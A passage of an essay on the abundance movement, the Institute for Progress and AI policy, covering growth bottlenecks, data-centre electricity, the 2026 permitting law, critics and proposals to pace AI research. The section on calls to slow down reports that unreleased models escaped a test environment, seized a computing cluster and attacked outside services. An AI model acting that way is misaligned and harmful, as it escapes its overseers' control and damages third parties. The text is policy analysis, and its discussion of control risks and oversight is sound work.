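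Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, states the bottleneck idea more generally in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). In one of his scenarios, AI continues the growth brought by earlier technologies such as electricity and semiconductors. In another, machines can do every task a person can do more cheaply, so growth could speed up sharply. Weak links, the tasks that output depends on but machines still do badly, could make the acceleration slow even if it eventually became large.

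Jones's argument supports the logic of the illustration, but it is not specific to government. A permit office is one of many possible weak links, along with construction crews, clinical trials and managers who have to reorganise a firm. A reform that helps people do a slow task faster can also become less valuable if machines learn to do the task themselves.

### How fast institutions can change

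In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products and the adoption of those products. They expect adoption to take decades because people, organisations and laws adapt slowly. Their main precedent is electricity, which raised factory productivity little until owners redesigned their buildings and the way people worked.

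Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Stapp that better technology will not produce growth by itself and that government has a role in spreading its benefits. They disagree with him about how far policy can shorten the delay. Stapp and Watney describe slow progress as the result of choices that Congress could make differently. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of the delay to the ordinary time that learning takes, and they consider some of it useful. A hospital, for example, has good reason to adopt a diagnostic system slowly when mistakes can kill patients. IFP also gives more weight to rapid change in AI itself, and in August 2026 it published 23 recommendations on preparing for increasingly automated AI research.

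Events in autumn 2026 fit the distinction Narayanan and Kapoor draw. OpenAI's models proved long-standing mathematical conjectures while three quarters of American businesses were still not using AI. But slow adoption is a weak argument for permitting reform, because most firms need no federal permit to adopt software. The abundance argument is stronger for the physical things AI requires, above all electricity.

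### Electricity for data centres

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026). In November 2026, the International Energy Agency projected that they would use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030 under governments' stated policies. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*.

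The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which will train models for OpenAI, should cost well over $40 billion and draw 1.2 gigawatts at its peak, as much as 313,000 typical American family homes, according to *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026). About 49 such campuses running at full power all year would use as much electricity as the whole increase the agency expects by 2030. Gillett argues that America has enough electricity for its data centres but struggles to deliver it to them. If so, new power stations will help only where the grid can carry their output.

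The International Energy Agency also names delays in grid connections as a limit on growth, along with shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment. Permitting reform would not increase the supply of memory chips. The agency found that planned projects far exceed what the grid can now support in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, so American environmental law cannot be the whole explanation. New supply also takes time. Arnab Datta, IFP's director of infrastructure policy, told a Lawfare podcast that building the nuclear supply chain, including its workforce, could take a decade.

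Grid connections are the bottleneck that government can ease soonest. On 18 June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates power transmission between states, told grid operators to speed up connections for data centres (Stan 2026, *FERC fast-tracks data centre grid connections*). The same month, IFP argued in *A Speed-for-Security Bargain for AI Data Centers* that FERC can speed up connections and harden the grid. The Launch Sequence also pairs speed with protection.

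FERC left the grid operators to work out the details. Commissioner David LaCerte warned that the agency would dictate solutions if they failed to act (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*). Five months later, developers still lacked the fast lane they had hoped for and faced rules more fragmented than ever (Allsup, 2026, *Data centers aren’t getting the federal fast lane they hoped for*).

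### The 2026 permitting law

Congress then passed the much broader Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. Republican senators Shelley Moore Capito and Mike Lee and Democratic senators Martin Heinrich and Sheldon Whitehouse released the bill at the end of September 2026. Heatmap's *The Senate’s Big Bipartisan Permitting Deal, Explained* (2026) describes it as the result of four years of effort under two presidents.

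The Senate passed the bill 62 to 33 on 19 November, with 15 members of the Democratic caucus in favour (Johansson, *Senate Permitting Bill*, 2026). The House approved the Senate's version as H.R. 2347 on 1 December, by 249 to 176 (EconoTimes, *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson's statement, *House Passes Historic Permitting Reform Legislation* (2026), confirms that this was the same bill. President Trump signed it into law on 3 December (The White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026).

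IFP's *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026), by Aidan Mackenzie, divides the bill into twelve topics. The first, transmission, probably matters most for AI. The bill is meant to get lines built between regions, connect new power sources faster and deploy more advanced grid technology. These parts have wide support. St. John (2026) reports in *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill* that even environmental groups that fought the bill called its transmission reforms vital.

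The BAAJA bill would require utilities to charge data centres more for transmission and use the extra money to lower other customers' charges. Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA*, estimate that these rules could collect $55 billion from data centres, $35 billion more than current policy might. Arnold Ventures, which also funds IFP, supported their study. Daniel Palken of Arnold Ventures made the case for the bill on a podcast with Roberts (2026), *What’s up with the new federal permitting reform bill?*. The extra $35 billion is less than the cost of the Abilene campus, so developers in a hurry may well accept it in return for faster connections. These payments could also weaken one source of public opposition, the fear that AI will raise household bills.

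The bill also cuts back the environmental reviews that Stapp and Potter criticised in 2024. Bookbinder (2026) writes in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, a critical memo on the October text, that fewer projects would need a NEPA review and agencies would face enforceable deadlines. Opponents would have 150 days to sue instead of six years, and would have to file directly in a federal appeals court. Bookbinder thinks the shorter time limit matters less than it seems, because plaintiffs already try to sue quickly. He objects more to other changes to court review, which he says would make what remains of NEPA unenforceable.

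How much this will speed up building depends on how much delay the old rules caused. *The Costs of Federal Permitting* (Bagley 2026), the fullest recent assessment, finds strong support for the claim that federal permitting substantially hinders infrastructure, but no reliable estimate of how much. The effect is hard to measure because researchers cannot count the projects that nobody proposed for fear of the process, and because officials might carry out many of the same studies even if Congress repealed the laws. Bagley also concludes that most of the burden comes from what agencies and developers do to protect themselves in court. That makes limits on lawsuits a more promising reform than page limits, although some people with good cases would lose the right to sue.

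IFP had also wanted a deal to provide what it calls permitting certainty. IFP's *How to Create Real Permitting Certainty*, published in February 2026, argues that the party out of power has little reason to support faster permits if the president can cancel the projects it cares about. Whitehouse and Heinrich had paused the talks because the administration was blocking offshore wind farms. To address this, the bill limits agencies' power over permits and backs those limits with strong remedies.

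Bookbinder considers these provisions the most dangerous part of the bill. By his reading, they bar any later government from tightening the terms of a project's federal permits, whatever happens, and make even the existing terms almost impossible to enforce. The conflict is hard to avoid because a rule that protects a wind farm from a hostile president can also protect a polluting plant from a later president who wants stricter limits. CBS News reported in *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law* (2026) that unions and the clean energy industry were on one side of the fight and environmental and tribal groups were on the other.

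IFP got much of the faster permitting that Stapp, its co-chief executive, had argued for, but the twelve topics in its explanation do not include the carbon price or the tighter particle limits that he and Potter wanted in return. Bookbinder argues that the bill also weakens the Clean Water Act and effectively repeals the Endangered Species Act, laws that protect the environment more directly than NEPA does.

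The benefits for AI will probably come slowly. *Congress notched the permitting reform win* (Camacho and Tamborrino, 2026) reports that FERC still has to write the rules on grid expansion and on what data centres pay, and that it can now override state governments in some cases. Utilities then have to plan and build the lines. A data centre on private land may never have needed a NEPA review, so the law will affect many developers mainly through the power supply.

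### Skilled workers

Data centres and laboratories also need people, and IFP sees visa rules as another policy limit on supply. In autumn 2026 it opposed a proposed $100,000 federal fee on a programme that lets foreign science and engineering graduates work in the United States after their degrees, arguing that the fee would devastate America's most important source of global talent. It also published a question-and-answer guide to the legal basis and likely effects of a proposed $103,000 fee on H-1B visas for skilled workers. Stapp had raised immigration earlier, in his June 2025 interview. Metacast, in its description of the interview, mentions a bipartisan deal that 75% of Americans support but politicians will not pursue. AI may reduce the need for some of these workers, particularly programmers, but people who can run experiments or build power systems become more valuable if testing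 and electricity are the bottlenecks.

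## Where other abundance writers and critics disagree about AI

Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson share most of IFP's diagnosis of why governments fail to build, but on AI they focus more than IFP does on what the technology is for and who profits from it. Critics on the left doubt that faster building will much help anyone except the largest technology companies. Since the summer of 2026, the movement has also faced a less familiar challenge from many of the people who develop the most advanced AI, who now want the means to slow it down.

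### Klein and Thompson

In Conversations with Tyler's *Ezra Klein on the Abundance Agenda* (2025), Tyler Cowen suggested that the federal government should prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task, partly by laying people off. Klein thought the government should first decide what it wanted the AI to do. He expected AI to produce "some kind of information that is going to overwhelm choke points somewhere". If it designs many more promising drugs, for example, regulators may need more reviewers, and laboratories will need more animals and volunteers for testing. Klein wanted managers to have more freedom to hire, fire and move staff, but he opposed firing people in the hope that AI would later do their jobs.

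Cowen then pictured a foreign aid agency with 350 employees plus AGI. Klein could imagine it, but he pointed out that someone would still have to vaccinate people and politicians would still have to decide whether they wanted to save lives abroad. A few days earlier, Klein had released *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025), an interview with Ben Buchanan, a former AI adviser in the Biden White House, about how ready the government was for AGI.

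Thompson has said more about jobs. In The Ezra Klein Show's *What We Got Right — and Wrong — in ‘Abundance’* (2026), recorded a year after the book came out, he conceded that the book had no "fully fleshed out AI policy". It opens with a science-fiction scene in which people work fewer hours and the public shares in AI's profits through taxes, because AI is built from human knowledge. Thompson would now turn both ideas into a programme. If AI cut the labour an economy needs by a fifth, everyone could work four days instead of five, or one worker in five could lose their job. Thompson wants the four-day week, but he did not explain which policies would bring it about. Mark Dunkelman, a historian of progressive government who was also on the episode, expected Americans to fill any spare time with more work.

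Klein was gloomier about the politics, and thought a progressive politics of technology was further away than at the start of 2025. He thought the public had good reason to believe that technology was concentrating power in a few hands. He also worried that "abundance" was coming to mean only efficiency.

Stapp and Klein largely agree on the role of the state, and both want agencies that can act quickly. Writing for IFP, Dan Turner-Evans applied Klein's point to a single programme when he criticised the Genesis Mission for having too many aims. Stapp has sounded more hopeful than Klein, naming AI in 2022 as a reason to think research could speed up again. They differ most over what to do with the gains from AI. Stapp's papers for IFP include no plan to tax AI companies or shorten the working week, and his colleagues' AI papers deal mainly with what gets built and how safely.

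### Yglesias on rogue AI

Matthew Yglesias, a journalist who has long argued for building more housing, is more worried about catastrophe. He wrote *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I* (Yglesias, 2026) after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Coxon believed that an AI capable of recursive self-improvement (building better AI systems that then do the same) had a non-trivial chance of causing human extinction. Yglesias had not expected the resignation to be big news, because he already knew that many AI company employees thought their work might kill everyone. He came to think it mattered because most people assume that anyone who really believed this would quit.

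Yglesias wants to prevent "a reckless sprint to recursive self-improvement". He asks sceptics to argue about whether people could lose control of AI instead of mocking those who worry about it, though he does not try to persuade them that the danger is real. He writes that the worriers may be eccentric, but so are the founders of successful long-shot companies, and that the worriers saw earlier than most how important AI would become. This is a fair answer to the mockery but weaker evidence of the danger, since someone can correctly predict that a technology will be powerful and still be wrong about whether people will lose control of it.

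### Who gains from the building

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, makes the harshest version of the left's case. In 2025 it called the abundance agenda "a very convenient tool for big AI to justify expanding its energy needs". It argues that AI companies chose to rely on ever larger models, which need more chips and electricity, and now want public money and quick approvals because politicians treat AI as a national priority. It warns that a country that builds its grid around these companies will find it hard to change course, which it describes as "a path dependency toward continued dominance by large AI firms". Stapp and Watney also use path dependence, but to argue that government should steer technology early, while AI Now is warning about the direction in which government is already steering it.

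AI Now also fears that data centres will use up the clean power that abundance writers hoped would replace fossil fuels, while politicians cite AI's needs as a reason to burn more gas and coal. It suggested in passing that progress from larger models might be slowing. That looks wrong after AI's mathematical results in 2026, but AI Now's objection about who pays and who profits does not depend on a slowdown.

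AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* argues that a data centre connecting to the grid in one town can raise electricity bills across the whole service region, and that a developer that meets resistance can move to a neighbouring district with weaker protections. One project that met opposition in Memphis moved across the state line. Housing reformers make a similar argument when they ask states to overrule towns that block new homes, because each town ignores how its decision affects everyone else.

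Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a federal moratorium on AI data centers in March 2026. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, presents it as a "reasonable pause" for the safety of humanity. In it, Sanders also objects to letting a few billionaires decide the country's future. Legislators in at least 12 states have introduced their own moratoriums, according to Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*.

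IFP has replied to the idea of a moratorium, though not through Stapp. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe broad bans on data centres as poorly reasoned because they would slow AI research and also deprive everyone else of new computing power. Thompson said on Klein's show that energy experts mostly blame higher electricity bills on scarce and expensive grid equipment, with tariffs adding to the expense. But data centres add to that shortage because they need transformers too. The permitting law of December 2026 offers a more practical answer to the problem of bills, since it would make data centres pay more for transmission if regulators write the rules well.

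IFP's public-goods projects partly answer the charge that abundance serves large companies, since anyone could use a public database of peptides or a safer version of an open-source library. But the projects are tiny compared with the boom in data centre construction. The Great Refactor would cost about $100 million, or 0.25 per cent of the cost of the Abilene data centre campus. Free data is also most valuable to those with the computers to train on it, so a public database could still widen the lead of the biggest developers.

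The remaining issue is how the gains are distributed. Fist, Khan and colleagues list concentrated power among the risks of automated research, since a company could keep its strongest models to itself and gain great economic power, or an advantage in areas such as cyber operations. They propose more disclosure and wider use of AI, but none of their 23 recommendations concerns taxing profits or protecting wages. IFP has at least raised the question of distribution by inviting ideas about workers' bargaining power in its call for new projects.

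People harmed by construction also need some way to object. Klein told Cowen that abundance "does not know what to do about the question of voice", and called this the argument against it that troubled him most. He wants residents to be able to say that a project will hurt them. He also notes that the people who attend planning meetings are often unrepresentative, and that lobbyists understand public comment periods better than the public does. Stapp's answer, published with Brian Potter, is to limit pollution directly and spend less time on procedure. The permitting law sped up procedure without tightening pollution limits, so the critics have a stronger case than they did in 2024.

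Researchers could test the dispute over costs by comparing household electricity bills in regions that pay similar prices for grid equipment but have gained different numbers of data centres. If bills still rise faster near the data centres once developers pay the new charges, AI Now is right about who bears the cost. The dispute over gains depends on whether competition turns AI's productivity into lower prices and higher wages, or a few companies keep most of the gains as profit.

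### Progress studies and effective altruism

The argument about pace was already under way in June 2024, when Clara Collier and Jason Crawford debated it by email in *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue!* Collier, who edits Asterisk, spoke for effective altruism. Crawford founded The Roots of Progress, an organisation that promotes the study of progress.

Crawford thought effective altruists see progress as almost unstoppable, and so believe that slowing a dangerous technology does little harm and gains time. He and his allies see progress as fragile because most inventive periods in history died out, and the Industrial Revolution was the first that kept accelerating. He also said that progress advocates distrust estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe because there are too many unknowns.

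Collier shared some of this distrust but thought Crawford's allies took it too far. She argued that most arguments about AI risk start from existing systems and look ahead a few years or decades, and that calling the risk unknowable means believing nobody can forecast AI at all. She also defended steering, for example by encouraging vaccines over tools for making bioweapons. Crawford agreed that societies can steer, but he heard far more praise for the idea than analysis of what to do in particular fields. He thought that without that analysis, the idea "quickly slides into generic calls to slow, pause, or halt progress".

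IFP has something in common with both camps. Its test for choosing issues and much of its early money came from effective altruism, while The Launch Sequence supplies the kind of detailed projects that Crawford found missing. Crawford's policies also overlapped with Collier's. He wanted companies to test models before release, monitor them afterwards and plan ahead for dangerous abilities, and he wanted stronger defences against pandemics and cyberattacks. He opposed new agencies that would approve models before release, and licences for chips or training runs. Collier replied that a competent regulator can be good for an industry, as in aviation, but she also noted that reasonable fears about nuclear weapons led to excessive regulation of nuclear power.

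### The calls to slow down

In June 2026 Anthropic urged a global pause on AI development (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). In July, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. Late that month more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI and Anthropic backed the statement, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed (Semafor 2026, *AI leaders back calls for US to pace tech development*).

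By September, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki was hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become "commonplace until shared safety bars are established" (Sloan, *Pacing consensus*, 2026). The Trump administration refused, saying "We can't pause" because China would not (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

These calls are awkward for abundance writers, who worry about the harm delay does and are used to seeing it imposed by neighbours, courts and officials who gain nothing from a project. Here the builders themselves want to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why they need help to do so. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but a company that slows down alone falls behind the rest. By IFP's own reasoning about public goods, markets will supply too little caution in that situation, and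 government has a case for stepping in.

*AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against pausing AI on the grounds that, if AI can replace human labour, it may raise growth rates tenfold or more and eventually drive almost all improvement in living standards. In that case, a pause now would be like pausing electricity in 1880.

Rough arithmetic can test the strength of that argument. The medical technologies on Jacob Trefethen's list would save about 3.6 million lives a year. With a little over 8 billion people alive, a one-year AI pause that delayed all these technologies by a year would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.04 percentage points. If the pause delayed an AI that could prevent all of the world's roughly 60 million annual deaths, the threshold would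 be about 0.7 points. Counting future generations would lower both thresholds. The chance that a pause would let a less careful developer take the lead would raise them, and could make the pause a mistake however few lives the delay itself took.

Crawford would probably object that nobody can measure such small changes in risk. That is true, but it means neither side can prove its case, and large losses from delay are not enough to rule out a pause. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who wants the United States and China to pause frontier research together, argues in the movement's own terms. He told Semafor that to benefit from "growth and abundance", "you need to avoid the risks involved".

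James Pethokoukis, a pro-growth writer on the right and a committed optimist, favours continued AI progress and has long doubted that government would do much to delay it. But in the summer he wrote that fear of self-improving AI might bring a slowdown, as he recounts in *FP! Week In Review #43* (Pethokoukis, 2026).

### What the public wants

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which 55% to 77% of respondents thought AI was moving too fast or wanted companies to slow down or stop.

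| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Answer counted | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Stop or slow down until safety can be evaluated | 77% | Not published | Not published |
| Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 82% | 59% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% |
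| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% | 64% | 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Companies should stop or slow down | 55% | 68% | 41% |

The wording matters a good deal. Quinnipiac offered a slowdown "until their safety can be evaluated", which is easier to support than the open-ended slowdown in the CBS question. Fox asked about the use of AI, months before the summer's security incidents, so its figure is a poor baseline for measuring a change in opinion. None of the questions mentioned a drawback, such as later cures or a Chinese lead. Relatively few people wanted to stop altogether, with 12% in the CBS poll and 30% in Quinnipiac's.

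The polls show a political problem for IFP, though they don't show that a slowdown would be wise. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites another poll, which found that 63% of Americans see at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". After a serious accident, that fear could lead to the kind of blunt ban that IFP most wants to avoid.

### IFP on automated AI research

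IFP answered the employees' letter in an August paper. Stapp is not one of the paper's seven authors, and searches found no response of his own to the calls for a slowdown, so his views on pacing remain unknown.

Fist, Khan and colleagues find some support for the claim that AI companies are close to automating their own research. The length of software tasks that AI can complete has been doubling about every seven months. On one open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved results by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. In a simple forecast, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, projects that more than 99% of AI research tasks will be automated by 2032. But in August 2026, independent tests by the research group Epoch AI did not yet show capabilities growing faster than before. The paper treats loss of control, concentrated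 power and attacks that advance faster than defences as plausible dangers that are hard to measure.

Writing for the Institute for Progress, they propose an "if-then" version of pacing. Experts would set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research. If a company crossed one, government would encourage it to move staff and computing power into safety research, defences or wider use of existing models. AI might still improve much faster than it does today. They do not think current conditions justify such a step, and in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its costs. So they looked for measures that would be worth having even if the risks turned out to be small. These fall into seven groups:

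- AI companies would reveal more about how much of their research AI does. Congress would require disclosure about risk management and incidents, and protect whistleblowers.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main source of AI expertise, would get at least $84 million a year and could place staff inside AI companies.
- CAISI would write guidelines in advance, including the risk thresholds and the response to each.
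- A consortium of government and industry would develop ways to check how a rival uses its AI chips without exposing its secrets.
- Federal agencies would spend more on defences against cyberattacks and biological threats.
- The United States would extend its lead through tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and more electricity and data centres.
- American officials would use their existing AI talks with China to prepare joint guidelines and means of verification.

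This is a shrewd answer to the cost-of-delay objection, because resources taken from the riskiest research would go to other useful work. But it may be harder than it sounds, because revenue from wider use of AI can pay for the next model, and research that makes models more reliable can also make them more capable. The thresholds also do not exist yet. If CAISI took two years to agree on them while the doubling continued, AI would by then be completing tasks about eleven times as long.

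The paper also goes further than Crawford would have liked in 2024. Fist, Khan and colleagues share his fear of a regulator that could be misused, and they avoid licences. But they want officials to track sales of American chips and intelligence agencies to monitor foreign computing power, which is close to the global tracking he called draconian. Their reason, which Crawford did not address, is that any American slowdown rests on trust without some way to check on China. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on the technology needed for such checks.

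Their plans for China partly conflict. In October IFP argued that the federal government could use its existing powers to double America's AI lead by the end of 2027. A longer lead would give the United States more time to deal with a dangerous model and more to offer in negotiations. But it might convince Chinese leaders that America wants an agreement mainly to stay ahead.

Independent measurements could settle some of this disagreement. If AI does a growing share of the research but outside tests show no faster growth in capabilities, the case for pacing will weaken. Large jumps in capabilities every few weeks would strengthen it, particularly in fields such as biology, where defences take months or years to reach people. A successful trial of verification between two companies that do not trust each other would also matter, because they could then slow down together without relying on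 each other's word.
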